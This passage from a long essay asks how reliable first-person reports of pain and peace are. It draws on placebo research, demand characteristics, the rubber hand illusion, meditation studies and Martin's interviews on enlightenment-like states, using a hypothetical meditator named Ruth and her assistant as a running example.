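felt pain = (a × expected pain + b × incoming signal) / (a + b)

where a and b are the precision of the expectation and of the signal. Suppose the signal from Ruth's knees corresponds to a 6 and she expects a 2. If her expectation is a third as precise as the signal, she feels a 5. If the two are equally precise, she feels a 4. Experiencing relief should make an expectation more precise than a promise does, because people who have only heard the promise must fill in the rest from their own histories. This would also explain why relief varied more from person to person in the studies that used words alone.

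Ruth has her teacher's promise and thousands of sittings in which the ache sometimes eased, so her expectation could be very precise. But the formula doesn't show whether her relief is real, because it would describe equally well how she picks a number when asked to rate her pain, with the pain itself unchanged.

### Cues about what is wanted

Participants in experiments often guess what the experimenter hopes to find. The psychologist Martin Orne called the hints they use demand characteristics, and defined them in 1962 as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". Corneille and Lush's *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* describes his view that participants generally want to be helpful. Participants who take the same test before and after a treatment can work out that the experimenter expects a change. An assistant that asks Ruth "Are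 you feeling calmer since the retreat?" gives her much the same hint.

Corneille and Lush distinguish three ways people go along with such cues. A person can fake the expected response. She can deliberately imagine the effect and so have a real experience that she knows she is producing, as people do when a novel makes them cry. Or she can produce the experience without realising it, which psychologists call phenomenological control.

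*The Role of Phenomenological Control in Experience* describes phenomenological control as the capacity to alter our experience so that it misrepresents reality in a way that suits our goals, and to sustain this for at least minutes despite clear contrary evidence. Hypnosis is the best-known setting for it. *Phenomenological Control as Cold Control* (Dienes, Lush and colleagues, 2022) argues that being easily hypnotised is one example of a general trait that people also use in many other situations. Corneille and Lush suggest speaking in tongues as a possible case, since it feels involuntary but fits the speaker's wish to show faith.

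They also cite a 1966 experiment in which people had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. It contained none, but in later interviews about 30% of the participants said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. Some may have been faking to please the psychologist, though that is an extreme claim to make for that reason.

The people who tasted salt may have described the taste correctly even though they were wrong about the water. If Ruth produces her evening calm in the same way, because she thinks a good meditator ought to be calm by then, she does feel calm and is mistaken only in thinking that it came by itself. Her report would be good evidence about her welfare that evening, but poor evidence that meditating has the same effect on people who don't expect it to.

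### The rubber hand

The main dispute about phenomenological control concerns the rubber hand illusion. A participant puts one hand out of sight and looks at a rubber hand while an experimenter strokes both with brushes. When the strokes are synchronized, many people say that they feel the touch on the rubber hand or that the rubber hand seems to be their own. They usually report much less of this when the strokes are not synchronized, so researchers use that condition as a control. The standard explanation is that the brain merges sight and touch.

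Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, suspected that participants were partly producing the experience to fit the situation. They tested 353 students on the rubber hand illusion and on a hypnotisability scale from 0 to 5, which measures how strongly people respond to suggestions, such as being told that a mosquito is on their hand. Students rated their agreement with statements about the illusion from −3 to 3. When the strokes coincided, each extra point of hypnotisability was associated with 0.57 points more agreement and a 0.58 cm larger shift, towards the rubber hand, in where students thought their hidden hand was.

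Hypnotisability explained 9% of the variation in the ratings and 2% of the variation in the shift. Lush and colleagues had not planned these analyses. They had tried to change students' expectations by telling one group that the illusion would be strongest with mismatched strokes, but the students apparently didn't believe it. The results are therefore correlations and can't show that expectation caused the illusion.

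Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*. They argued that Lush and colleagues should have measured the illusion as the difference in ratings between matched and mismatched strokes, which hypnotisability did not predict. Even the least hypnotisable quarter of the students reported the illusion. More hypnotisable students gave higher ratings in both conditions and agreed more with a control statement that the rubber hand had begun to look like their own. Ehrsson and colleagues conclude that suggestibility has a broad influence, which might include a simple bias in how people answer. Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020) had reported a similar result in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis provides new insights*. Their 21 highly hypnotisable participants reported more ownership of the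 hand overall than the 19 less hypnotisable ones, but the timing of the strokes made about the same difference to both groups.

In a reply, Lush and Seth (2022) argue that the difference between conditions is itself suspect, because students expected matched strokes to work better. Students good at phenomenological control could meet that expectation by having the experience, and the others by adjusting their answers. This is possible, but it requires two quite different processes to produce differences of about the same size. Their argument about the statement "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand" is stronger. Their model predicts even mild agreement with it only for students who scored above 2 for hypnotisability, about the top 31%.

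Slater and Ehrsson (2022) used the same data to compare the explanations directly in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*. The timing of the strokes mattered two to three times as much as the other factors. Hypnotisability made a modest contribution, and students' stated expectations almost none. However, participants can also take the timing as a cue, and one rating of expectation won't capture everything they picked up. Both sides can accept that suggestible people report more of the experience in either condition, which alone would distort comparisons between people.

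Some experiences may be much more open to phenomenological control than others. *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* reports four studies with 2,042 participants. Phenomenological control accounted for much of the scalp tingling that some people feel in response to certain sounds, and for the sounds that some hear when watching silent images. It didn't account for the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. In the last study, direct suggestions changed the tingling and the imagined sounds in people with a high capacity for phenomenological control, which is causal evidence. None of these studies tested peace of mind, but it seems more like the tingling than like the perceived length of a line.

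### Behaviour that people don't think to adjust

Researchers can try to separate changed experience from changed words by looking for effects on behaviour that nobody has asked about. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, people who had taken a placebo painkiller reported less pain of their own and did less to reduce another person's pain when helping took effort. Someone who only wanted to please the experimenter would have no obvious reason to become less helpful, so the placebo probably changed more than what people said. But the drop in helping doesn't measure how much their own pain fell, and its cause is unclear, since they rated the other person's pain no lower than the control group did.

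Indirect measures lose much of their value when people can guess the expected result. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021), in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, described the rubber hand procedure to 140 people and showed them a video of about a minute, but did not have them take part. On average, they predicted that they would misjudge the position of their hidden hand by 4.5 cm towards the rubber hand after matched strokes, and by 1.7 cm after mismatched ones. Participants could therefore produce the expected pattern simply by doing what they thought should happen, even though researchers had treated this shift as a more objective sign of the illusion than ratings.

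Precise timing is harder to guess. Ehrsson and colleagues point out that the illusion fades as the delay between the strokes grows and disappears beyond about 200 to 300 milliseconds, a figure few participants are likely to know. Lush, Seth and Dienes answer that participants don't need to know the figure, since someone who expects the illusion with matched strokes can report it whenever the strokes seem roughly matched.

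Tasks with right and wrong answers help with the problem of changed standards. *Objectively quantifying subjective phenomena* examines an illusion in which ordinary faces look grotesque when they flash past one after another. Ratings of how distorted the faces looked were substantially biased, so the researchers created faces that really were distorted and asked people to tell them from normal ones, either after a run of 15 flashes or after a single flash, which produces no illusion. This task doesn't require people to decide how grotesque a face must look to get a high rating.

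In a similar test for pain, the experimenter would heat the treated arm and ask the participant to adjust the heat on her other arm until both hurt equally. If Prodicaine had changed only her standard for calling something "painful", she should choose the same temperature for both arms, because she would apply the new standard to both. If it had dulled the pain, she should choose a lower temperature for the untreated arm. She could still cheat, or set the heat according to what she thought the cream should do, so the test controls for changed standards better than for demand characteristics.

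### Physiological measures

A bodily response is useful evidence if a person can't easily produce it on purpose. Skin conductance, which rises when sweating increases with arousal, is weaker evidence than it seems, because a participant can raise it by biting her tongue, as Corneille and Lush note. In their second study, Lush, Seth and Dienes told 45 people that an experimenter would suddenly stab the rubber hand while electrodes recorded the participant's response. When asked in which condition the experimenter would expect the larger response, 41 chose matched strokes. Hypnotic suggestion can also change skin conductance, so even a real bodily response may not show whether the illusion or the expectation of it was responsible.

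Bodily measures and reports can also disagree. *Placebo Effects on Stress, but Not on Pain Reports* (Vambheim, Daniali and Flaten, 2021) measured pain, stress and blood pressure in two experiments with a placebo cream, and found that the cream reduced stress but not reported pain. If participants had merely wanted to confirm that a painkiller worked, we would expect them to have lowered their pain ratings. But stress can decrease without pain decreasing, so an assistant that saw Ruth's heart rate fall during a sitting could not infer that her knees had stopped hurting. Brain measures carry more specific information, but researchers still have to decide which part of pain each one represents, as the disagreement between the NPS and the SIIPS shows.

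### Asking people what they thought was expected

Researchers can also ask participants afterwards what they thought the experiment was about, but a helpful participant may think she is not supposed to know. Corneille and Lush describe a study by Nichols and Maner in which the researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, yet none admitted to knowing it when asked at the end. A detailed questionnaire has the opposite fault, because it can suggest the hypothesis to people who had never thought of it.

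Asking people who haven't taken part avoids both problems, since they have nothing to conceal and no experience to reinterpret. If they predict the result correctly, demand characteristics could have produced it, but Orne himself stressed that this doesn't show they did. People can also correctly predict real effects, such as the pain of a stubbed toe.

*Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation* illustrates how limited the conclusion should be. Some people with an amputated hand report feeling it when someone touches their face, and neuroscientists have built theories of brain reorganisation on such reports. The researchers found that suggestion and expectation could induce these sensations, which makes the earlier reports an unreliable basis for the theories. Yet one participant had such sensations from his neck in daily life, and the researchers don't rule out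 that they occur spontaneously. Similarly, showing that a teacher's words can make students report peace would not show that Ruth's peace comes from her teacher's words.

### Sham treatments

A sham treatment is meant to create the same expectations as the real one without its active ingredient. In *Magnitude, response, and psychological determinants of placebo effects in chronic low-back pain*, patients' pain averaged 5.2 out of 10 before treatment. A placebo injection reduced it by 54% at first and by 29% after seven hours. A real local anaesthetic reduced pain by 44% at first, so at that point it showed no advantage over the placebo.

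A doctor can use that comparison to decide whether the anaesthetic is worth using, but not to learn how the patients felt. If they all reported less pain to be polite, the politeness would cancel out of the difference between the groups. The 54% would still include it, along with any real relief and the ordinary ups and downs of back pain. To separate out those ups and downs, researchers need a group that receives nothing. *Placebo hypoalgesia induced by operant conditioning* included one, and found that people felt less pain after an experimenter applied an inactive ointment than with no ointment, even though nobody had told them what the ointment was for.

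The sham must also be as convincing as the real treatment. *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness* studied an illusion that depends on vibrating a tendon in the arm. The sham was to vibrate the skin about 4 cm away, which should have no physiological effect. Few studies check their shams as carefully as this one, which described both procedures to 72 outsiders and asked how each would affect a person's ability to reach for a line. The predictions were similar for the two, so a difference in reaching would be hard to attribute to expectation.

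A comparison is unfair if one experience is harder to produce than the other, even when people expect both equally. Lush, Seth and Dienes point out that someone might easily imagine owning a rubber hand but struggle to feel a touch on it. They recommend first matching expectations and then using direct suggestion to check that both experiences are equally easy to produce.

### Incentives and practice

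Paying people for accuracy works when someone can check the answer, as with the observers who earned more for describing another person's choices correctly. Nobody can check a pain rating, but researchers can give people a reason to act on their pain, for example by asking how much money they would want for another burst of heat on each patch of skin. Someone who accepts less for the Prodicaine patch is at least willing to act on her rating. She might be acting on her belief that the cream works, though, so researchers learn more if they ask after several bursts.

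Rewards can also create the effect they are supposed to test. *Placebo hypoalgesia induced by operant conditioning* compared verbal, token and social rewards and punishers as ways of producing placebo pain relief. If people receive approval whenever they report less pain, they may learn to feel less pain or only to report less, and the ratings will look the same either way.

*Accurate pain reporting training diminishes the placebo response* (Treister, Lawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised, double-blind trial in which training people to report pain accurately reduced their response to a placebo. Part of that response may therefore have been inaccurate reporting. But the training may also have made people attend more closely to the pain, so that expectation eased it less. In that case, the training would have removed real relief.

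Ruth's wish to be rid of the reminders also gives her an incentive to report high ratings. On evenings when the reminders aren't under discussion, the assistant could ask her the same neutral question about how she feels. If her ratings are just as high, that wish probably doesn't explain them, though her teacher's promises still might.

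## Whether contemplative training makes reports more accurate

Ruth's teacher has given her a skill to practise as well as a set of promises. If she has meditated for two hours a day for 25 years, she has spent about 18,000 hours watching her own mind and may have become better at it than most people. Her assistant could then trust her reports more than a beginner's, much as one trusts a piano tuner to say whether a note is flat. But Ruth has nothing like a tuner's tuning fork to check her reports of her moods against.

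### The trained observer

The scientific version of this idea is neurophenomenology, a research programme that the neuroscientist Francisco Varela set out in the 1990s. Varela wanted researchers to use careful first-person descriptions of experience to guide their study of the brain. He and two later advocates, Antoine Lutz and Evan Thompson, saw contemplative training as a way to get better descriptions. In an early experiment, Lutz, Varela and colleagues asked people to look for a hidden three-dimensional shape in random dots and to describe how prepared they had felt to see it. When people felt prepared, they performed better and activity at the front of their brains was more synchronised, according to *Executive control and felt concentrative engagement following intensive meditation training* (Zanesco, King and colleagues, 2013).

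First-person descriptions of experience can be informative, but neurophenomenology also predicts that people with contemplative training will give more accurate ones. To test this, researchers need an independent measure of whatever people are reporting and a record of how accurate they were before they trained. Ideally, researchers would also assign the training at random, because people who keep meditating for decades are unusual. Suppose that half of 100 beginners observe themselves well and half badly, and that training changes nobody. If 40% of the good observers and 10% of the bad ones are still meditating ten years later, the remaining group has 20 good observers and 5 bad ones, so the experts would look much more accurate than the beginners.

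Training might also improve one part of reporting without improving the others. Ruth could become more sensitive and notice a faint ache that she used to miss. Her vocabulary could improve, so that she uses "calm" and "numb" consistently for different states. Or her confidence could better match how often she is right. A wine student can learn to use "tannic" correctly without tasting anything she couldn't taste before, and she can become more confident without getting better at tasting or describing wine.

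### Body scans and touch

*Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy* (Fox, Zakarauskas et al., 2012) provides the most direct support for the claim that contemplative training makes reports more accurate. The study included 38 people with between 1 and 15,000 hours of meditation experience. Each spent about half an hour on a body scan, moving their attention slowly over the body and noting what they felt. They then rated how clear or intense the sensations had been in 20 regions, from 1 to 9. Everyone had to use the whole scale, so the ratings compared regions within each person's body.

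Fox and colleagues compared these ratings with two measures of sensitivity to touch. One was how far apart two points on the skin must be before people feel them as two. The other was how much of the brain's touch area serves each region of the body, adjusted for the region's size. They ranked the regions on both measures, averaged the ranks, and correlated the result with each person's ratings. The mean correlation was 0.44 for the nine most experienced meditators, who averaged 7,231 hours of practice, and −0.11 for the nine least experienced, who averaged 28 hours. Experience with other kinds of meditation also predicted a closer match, even after the researchers allowed for time spent on body scans.

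However, the benchmarks were averages from earlier research, based on 48 volunteers for the skin and 126 neurosurgery patients for the brain. Fox and colleagues did not measure the meditators' own sensitivity, which they call the most notable limitation. If Ruth's true pattern of sensations correlates with the average map at 0.7, a perfect report would score 0.7, but she could score 1 by remembering which parts of the body are supposed to be most sensitive and rating them accordingly.

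Experts have had more chance to learn what they are supposed to feel, since body-scan instructors teach that sensations vary in strength across the body. When Fox and colleagues averaged the experts' ratings before comparing them with the map, the correlation rose to 0.87. But if the experts all believed that fingertips should feel vivid, averaging would not remove that shared bias.

The novices may also have been more accurate than their scores suggest. They gave their highest ratings to the back, abdomen and chest, which are among the least sensitive regions on the map. But the map shows how finely skin detects touch, and nobody was touching them. Someone new to sitting still for half an hour might well feel an aching back and the movement of her breath more strongly than her fingertips. Her ratings would then describe her experience correctly and still disagree with the map.

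Tasks with right and wrong answers avoid this problem. Zanesco and colleagues describe an experiment by Mirams and colleagues, who tested people with touches so faint that they could barely feel them. After six days of body-scan practice, people made fewer mistakes about whether a touch had occurred. Training may therefore make people somewhat more sensitive to touch, and it may not take decades. Neither experiment tested whether it also makes them more sensitive to tiredness or low mood.

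### Heartbeats and confidence

Meditators often say that practice makes them more aware of the inside of the body. Sahib Khalsa and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Interoceptive awareness in experienced meditators* by asking people to detect their own heartbeats at rest. They compared two groups of experienced meditators, one Tibetan Buddhist and one Kundalini, with nonmeditators. The meditators were no better at the task, but they found it easier and rated their own performance higher.

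Other heartbeat studies have had different results. Bornemann and Singer (2017) reported that accuracy rose steadily over nine months of contemplative training. The test itself is part of the problem. In one common version, people count their heartbeats, and someone who knows her usual pulse can do quite well without feeling anything. Abdoun, Zorn and colleagues (2019), in *Training novice practitioners to reliably report their meditation experience*, call the results on experienced meditators mixed and contradictory, and suggest that weak methods may be part of the reason. Results on emotion are also mixed. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which long-term meditators' reports of their feelings matched their bodily arousal more closely than other people's did, and others with unclear results or no difference.

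Psychologists can test confidence more directly by asking people to make many small judgements, such as whether a word appeared on an earlier list, and to say how sure they are each time. A person has good metacognition, or knowledge of her own thinking, if she is surer when she is right than when she is wrong. Benjamin Baird and colleagues (2014) found that, compared with a course on nutrition, two weeks of meditation training improved metacognition for memory but not for perception. Carlos Schmidt and colleagues (2019) found that metacognition did not change after training focused on mental events and got worse after training focused on the body.

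These results are too inconsistent to give the assistant a good reason to treat Ruth's certainty as more informative than anyone else's. Khalsa's result suggests it could be less informative, at least for faint bodily signals. But one null result about heartbeats doesn't show that meditators are overconfident in general, and a resting heartbeat is much harder to feel than an aching knee.

### Learning a shared vocabulary

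Abdoun, Lutz and colleagues gave 42 people who had never meditated a weekend course that taught them to describe experience in a common set of terms. An instructor introduced each term through an exercise. To learn "aperture", the breadth of attention, participants narrowed their attention to the breath and then opened it to sounds and sights. They also discussed their experiences in groups, where they could notice if they were using a word differently. The researchers compare the method to a wine taster's apprenticeship. After the course, the participants practised at home for an average of about 16 minutes a day.

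Weeks or months later, 25 of the novices and 25 experts with more than 10,000 hours of practice each meditated in a brain scanner while doing a simple visual task. After each block of about six minutes, they rated their experience from 1 to 7. Both groups reported wider aperture during "open monitoring" than during "focused attention", but the names of the two practices reveal the expected answer, as Abdoun and colleagues acknowledge.

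The ratings of stability (how steady the mind had been) are better evidence. When attention wanders, people's response times usually become more irregular, and few participants would think to adjust that irregularity to match their ratings. Novices' response times varied less in blocks they rated as more stable. The average correlation was about −0.25, compared with −0.14 for ratings of clarity, so the novices seem to have used the two words for somewhat different things. Novices with more hours of practice distinguished the two more sharply. Those hours depended partly on how long people happened to wait for a slot in the scanner, so general diligence probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

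A correlation of −0.25 is still weak, since stability ratings accounted for only about 6% of the variation in regularity. The ratings were also coarse, with 41 of the 50 participants using only three of the seven points for stability and clarity. The researchers did not test the novices before the course or include a group that meditated without learning the terms, so they can't tell whether the vocabulary lessons, the meditation or neither made the reports informative.

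Abdoun and colleagues estimate that novices needed 20 to 40 hours of practice to distinguish stability from clarity as well as the experts did. If that is roughly right, most of Ruth's 18,000 hours have added little to this skill, and the assistant shouldn't give her more credit for each additional year of practice.

Unlike Abdoun and colleagues, Zanesco and colleagues compared people before and after training. They tested 26 people at the start and end of a month-long silent retreat, and 24 similar people who stayed at home. For 32 minutes, participants watched lines appear on a screen and had to click for every long one but not for the occasional short one. They then rated how well they had concentrated, on a scale with a maximum of 28.

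| | Retreat, before | Retreat, after | Home, before | Home, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt concentration | 20.7 | 23.7 | 20.5 | 20.3 |
| Variability of response times | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

People on the retreat felt more concentrated and responded more regularly, and those who reported larger gains in concentration tended to show larger gains in regularity. Their sense of having improved was therefore at least partly correct. But their ratings did not track their performance more closely than the other group's did, so the results don't show that the retreat made them better observers. Across both groups, felt concentration explained 8% of the differences in regularity at the first session and 40% at the second. The people who stayed at home had also done the task before the second session, so familiarity with it is a more likely explanation for this increase than the retreat.

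A benefit from training may have been hard to detect in this comparison, because the people who stayed at home already averaged more than 1,700 hours of meditation. Even so, the case that training improves vocabulary is stronger than the case for confidence, provided the terms are ones that teachers teach and researchers can check against behaviour, such as "steady". Nobody has found a response time that corresponds to "deeply at peace", and consistent use of the phrase wouldn't show that it is accurate, because a group whose members all learned to call exhaustion "peace" would also use the word consistently.

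### Pain: intensity and unpleasantness

Pain researchers often ask people to rate both the intensity and the unpleasantness of pain. In *Mindfulness Meditation-Based Pain Relief Employs Different Neural Mechanisms*, Zeidan, Emerson and colleagues (2015) explained the difference to participants by comparing pain to the sound of a radio. Intensity is like loudness, while unpleasantness depends on loudness and other things, so even a quiet song can be unbearable.

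Lutz and colleagues (2013) applied painful heat to the wrists of 14 novices and 14 expert meditators with more than 10,000 hours of training. *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief* (Ploesser and Martin, 2024) reports that the experts found the heat as intense as the novices did but less unpleasant. Perlman and colleagues (2010) had found the same pattern in a smaller group, but only while the experts practised open monitoring. A review of brain-imaging studies, *Altered Neural Activity Associated with Mindfulness during Nociception*, likewise concludes that practitioners' distress falls more consistently than their ratings of intensity.

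The experts' tradition gives them a reason to lower their ratings of unpleasantness but not of intensity, whereas a wish to seem tough would probably lower both. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* (Zeidan, Baumgartner and Coghill, 2019) describes a Buddhist scripture that likens pain to being struck by an arrow, and an untrained person's distress about the pain to a second arrow, which does not strike a trained person. An expert who knew this teaching would expect to feel the heat fully but mind it less. The brain scans offer some independent support for the ratings, because before the heat arrived the experts showed less activity in regions associated with anxiety, and those with the most practice tended to show the least. They may well have dreaded the pain less, though the evidence comes from 14 people who had chosen a life of meditation.

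### Mindfulness against a sham

Self-selection is less of a problem when researchers assign beginners to training at random. Zeidan and colleagues did this with healthy volunteers and analysed data from 75 of them. Each attended four 20-minute sessions of one of four kinds. The mindfulness group learned to follow the breath and to notice thoughts and sensations without judging them. The sham group also believed they were learning mindfulness meditation, but the instructor only told them to take a deep breath every two or three minutes "as we sit here in meditation". The third group received petroleum jelly and were told it was lidocaine, a real anaesthetic. As in the Prodicaine study, the researchers secretly lowered the heat during these sessions. The fourth group listened to an audiobook about natural history.

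The researchers then scanned everyone during bursts of 49 °C heat on the calf, first at rest and then while they meditated or after they had used the cream. For the second set of scans, the audiobook group lay still with their eyes closed. Gabriel Riegner and colleagues later applied pain signatures to scans from 115 people in two earlier trials, according to *Mindfulness Meditation and Placebo Modulate Different Brain Patterns To Reduce Pain* (2024) from NCCIH, the US government centre for research on complementary medicine, which funded the work. They used the NPS, the SIIPS and a signature of the negative emotions that accompany pain. The table combines the changes in ratings that Zeidan and colleagues found with the signature results from Riegner's analysis.

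| Condition | Intensity rating | Unpleasantness rating | NPS | Negative-emotion signature | SIIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness | −27% | −44% | Fell | Fell | No clear change |
| Placebo cream | −11% | −13% | Did not fall | Did not fall | Fell |
| Sham meditation | −8% | −27% | Did not fall | Did not fall | Rose |
| Audiobook | +14% | +18% | Did not fall | Did not fall | No clear change |

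The placebo cream produced the same pattern that Prodicaine had produced in a much larger group. Mindfulness produced a different pattern, and its effect on the NPS is hard to explain as participants reporting less pain to be polite. The lower ratings in the mindfulness group therefore probably reflect a change in how their brains handled the heat. The sham group's results are more puzzling, because their ratings fell while none of the three signatures did. They may have felt relief that the signatures don't detect, or they may have changed only their answers.

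The signature results are less independent of the ratings than they look. Riegner's group sizes match Zeidan's once 40 people from another trial are added, so most of the participants appear to be the same. The analysis adds information about those people's brains but only partly replicates the earlier experiment.

Participants' expectations could also have affected their reports. To check that the sham was convincing, Zeidan and colleagues asked both meditation groups how effectively they had meditated, and the average ratings were nearly identical (3.95 and 3.85 out of 10). But people can believe they are meditating equally well and still expect different amounts of pain relief. The mindfulness group, unlike the sham group, was taught that sensations are "momentary" and "fleeting", which is a hint about how the heat should feel.

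Breathing also slowed more in the mindfulness group during the heat, from 17 breaths a minute to 9, compared with about 17 to 11 in the sham group. Slower breathing predicted lower unpleasantness in the sham group but not in the mindfulness group, so it probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of mindfulness. It complicates the brain data, though, because slow breathing changes blood flow, which the scanner measured. Zeidan and colleagues adjusted their analysis for this.

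Other trials have found less difference between mindfulness and a sham. *Pain, mindfulness, and placebo* (Lopes, Sampaio and Tavares, 2024) reviews two such trials by Davies and colleagues. In the first, with 93 people, real and sham mindfulness raised pain tolerance by similar amounts. Neither reduced ratings compared with no treatment, although people rated the heat as less unpleasant after real mindfulness than after the sham.

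The second trial, with 153 people, tested the effects of training and belief separately. Participants received either real or sham mindfulness training, and the researchers told half of each group that it was real and half that it was a sham. A fifth group received nothing. People who received any training did better than those who received none, but neither the kind of training nor what the researchers told them made a detectable difference. However, those who believed they had received real mindfulness training tolerated more pain, whichever kind they had received, and their expectation of relief accounted for the link. Davies's participants trained mostly at home from recordings, which may have been too little for the real technique to show an advantage. Lopes and colleagues also note that the measured benefit of mindfulness for pain generally shrinks as the comparison treatment more closely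 resembles it.

### Long-term meditators and the pain signatures

The beginners in these trials were all unlike Ruth. Zeidan and colleagues excluded anyone who had meditated before or who practised a meditative religion, and their participants trained for 80 minutes in total. Zeidan, Baumgartner and Coghill argue that brief and extensive training relieve pain through different brain processes, so results from one group may not apply to the other.

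In *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training*, Wielgosz and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned beginners to an eight-week mindfulness course, a health course of the same length with an equally supportive group, or a waiting list, and 91 people provided usable data. The neurologic pain signature (NPS), a brain-imaging measure of pain response, fell 0.43 standard deviations more after the mindfulness course than after the health course, a result of borderline statistical significance. People's ratings did not show this difference. Unpleasantness fell by 1.0 on a 20-point scale after the mindfulness course and by 1.2 after the health course.

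The 30 long-term meditators showed the opposite mismatch. They reported less pain than 115 people who had never meditated, but their NPS and SIIPS responses were no different. *Can You Feel the Burn?*, an editorial on the study, specifies that the meditators rated both the intensity and the unpleasantness of the pain lower. Among the meditators, those who had spent more time on intensive retreats had lower SIIPS responses, while hours of daily practice made no clear difference.

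If Ruth rates the pain in her knees 3 and a scan shows the response expected from a beginner who says 6, we can't tell from the scan whether her training has changed her pain, her standard for "painful" or only her answer. Wielgosz's data fit all three explanations, and Ruth's expertise is no reason to favour the first.

The accuracy of a person's pain reports depends on how closely her ratings follow changes in what she feels, so a lower average rating doesn't show whether meditators report pain more accurately. Researchers could test part of this by giving people many bursts of heat at different temperatures, in random order, before and after training. If training improves sensitivity, people should get better at telling 46 °C from 47 °C. If it improves their use of the scale, they should rate the same temperature more consistently. If it makes their confidence better match their consistency,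 they should be less sure of the ratings that turn out to be inconsistent. A trained meditator could do better on all three measures and still rate every burst as less unpleasant than a beginner would.

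## Reports shaped by a belief system

Ruth's teachers taught her a technique and told her that it would make craving fall away, quiet her mind, and show her that there was never a self to be troubled. These teachings are part of a belief system, a shared body of doctrine that includes what its followers should experience and how to describe it. When Ruth says that she is at peace and has stopped craving things, she is saying what an experienced meditator in her tradition ought to say.

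Her report could match the doctrine because the doctrine is right about her. Her teachers have watched many students practise and may know what practice does. But if she would have described her evening in those words however it had gone, the assistant learns very little from them. To tell which is closer to the truth, the assistant needs reports from times when the doctrine predicts one experience and her circumstances suggest another, such as after a death in the family.

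### Peace after two deaths

Martin (2020), in *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences*, reports interviews with 319 adults who said they lived in the kind of lasting state that religious writers have called enlightenment or union with God. Most interviews took six to twelve hours. Participants generally described a weaker or absent sense of self, far fewer thoughts about themselves, and a sense that everything was fundamentally all right.

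To take part, a person had to have been in this state for at least a year and belong to a community that accepted the claim. These criteria were a sensible way to find people, but they limit what the interviews can show. Martin came across 17 people who said they had lost the state, nine of them during extreme stress. Because they no longer qualified, he did not give them full interviews, so the sample can't show how well such peace survives hardship.

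Martin followed up with three participants whose lives had become very stressful. He describes one in detail, a retired doctor in his sixties whom he had known for more than twenty years. Within a week the man's father and sister died, and he was having serious trouble with one of his children. Over dinner he told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful and positive. A colleague of Martin's took the man's girlfriend aside at the bar and asked her about signs of stress. She said he was sleeping badly, his appetite was off, his muscles were tense, his health was suffering and his mood had noticeably changed. He had noticed none of this, although he was trained as a doctor to notice such signs. Martin says he observed the same with the other two participants.

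The doctor may have been distressed but unable to see it because he had thought of himself as peaceful for years, much as Schwitzgebel missed his own anger about the dishes. Slate Star Codex's *The PNSE Paper*, a 2019 blog post on an earlier version of the study, first presents the case this way, as an example of participants being plainly mistaken about their experience. By the end, though, the post describes such people as not feeling a stress that is present in their bodies. If so, the doctor was right that he felt peaceful, even while his body was under strain from two bereavements.

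For a hedonist, the doctor had either a terrible week or a rather good one, depending on which reading is right. His girlfriend's remark about his mood is some evidence that the week was terrible, if she was picking up on how he felt. But it isn't decisive, because a man who feels calm but has slept badly may still be irritable with people. Reports prompted by random beeps through the day would have been better evidence than a summary over dinner.

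On either reading, the doctor missed his own poor sleep and appetite, which he could have checked. Slate Star Codex quotes a similar observation from private yoga sessions that Martin arranged after several participants said they had become more aware of their bodies. When the instructor put her hand on a tense muscle and asked the participant to relax it, the participant would insist that it was already relaxed. Ruth's assistant could therefore accept that she feels at peace without treating this as evidence that her body is coping with five hours' sleep.

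Three anecdotes are weak evidence, though not as weak as "three out of 319" would suggest, because Martin looked for a mismatch in only three people and found it in all three. Still, if a mismatch occurred in just 37% of such cases, three in a row would turn up about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Nobody recorded the men's sleep or measured their muscle tension. There was also no comparison with bereaved people who had never meditated, many of whom also say they are coping, so the doctor's calm may have nothing to do with his beliefs.

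### Certainty about one's own version

Martin's participants were often very sure of themselves, and many felt that they had received deep truths and did not want anyone to question them. Martin sorted their accounts into numbered "locations" along a line. People in Location 3 described union with God or with an all-pervading consciousness, and one dominant emotion that mixed compassion, joy and love. People in Location 4 said they had no emotions, no sense of making choices and no sense of a divine presence. Participants who had known only one location, or whose group officially approved certain ones, found it hard to accept that people with different accounts were in the same kind of state. Some told Martin that his project obviously had no way to separate valid experiences from invalid ones.

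Martin told a well-known Theravada Buddhist teacher about a participant who had no emotions and no sense of agency. The teacher argued that this person was stuck in a jhana, a temporary meditative absorption that his tradition does not count as enlightenment. He was so certain that he entered the jhana himself and had Martin interview him there to compare the answers. He reconsidered only after he got to know the other participant and one of his own most advanced students moved into the same condition. He later reported experiencing it too.

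People who moved between locations are the best evidence of how far such certainty can be trusted, because they held two different views in turn. Christians who passed from Location 3 to Location 4 lost their sense of God and the certainty it had given them, and often gained a new and deeper certainty. If the earlier experience is taken to show that God is present, and the later one that there is no such presence, at least one of them was misleading, yet both felt like knowledge. Almost all participants said they would not go back to an earlier condition, but some who did go back then preferred it. These preferences show that participants were content where they were, but give little help in ranking the conditions.

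Communities that reject differing accounts also affect what an outsider hears. Suppose 100 people practise the same method, and 60 come to feel a loving union while 40 feel very little. If their community recognises only the union as success, the 40 will tend to leave, keep quiet or describe their experience differently. A researcher who recruits through the community then meets 60 people who all agree, and could easily attribute their agreement to the method instead of the community's rule.

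### Denying the self and fearing its loss

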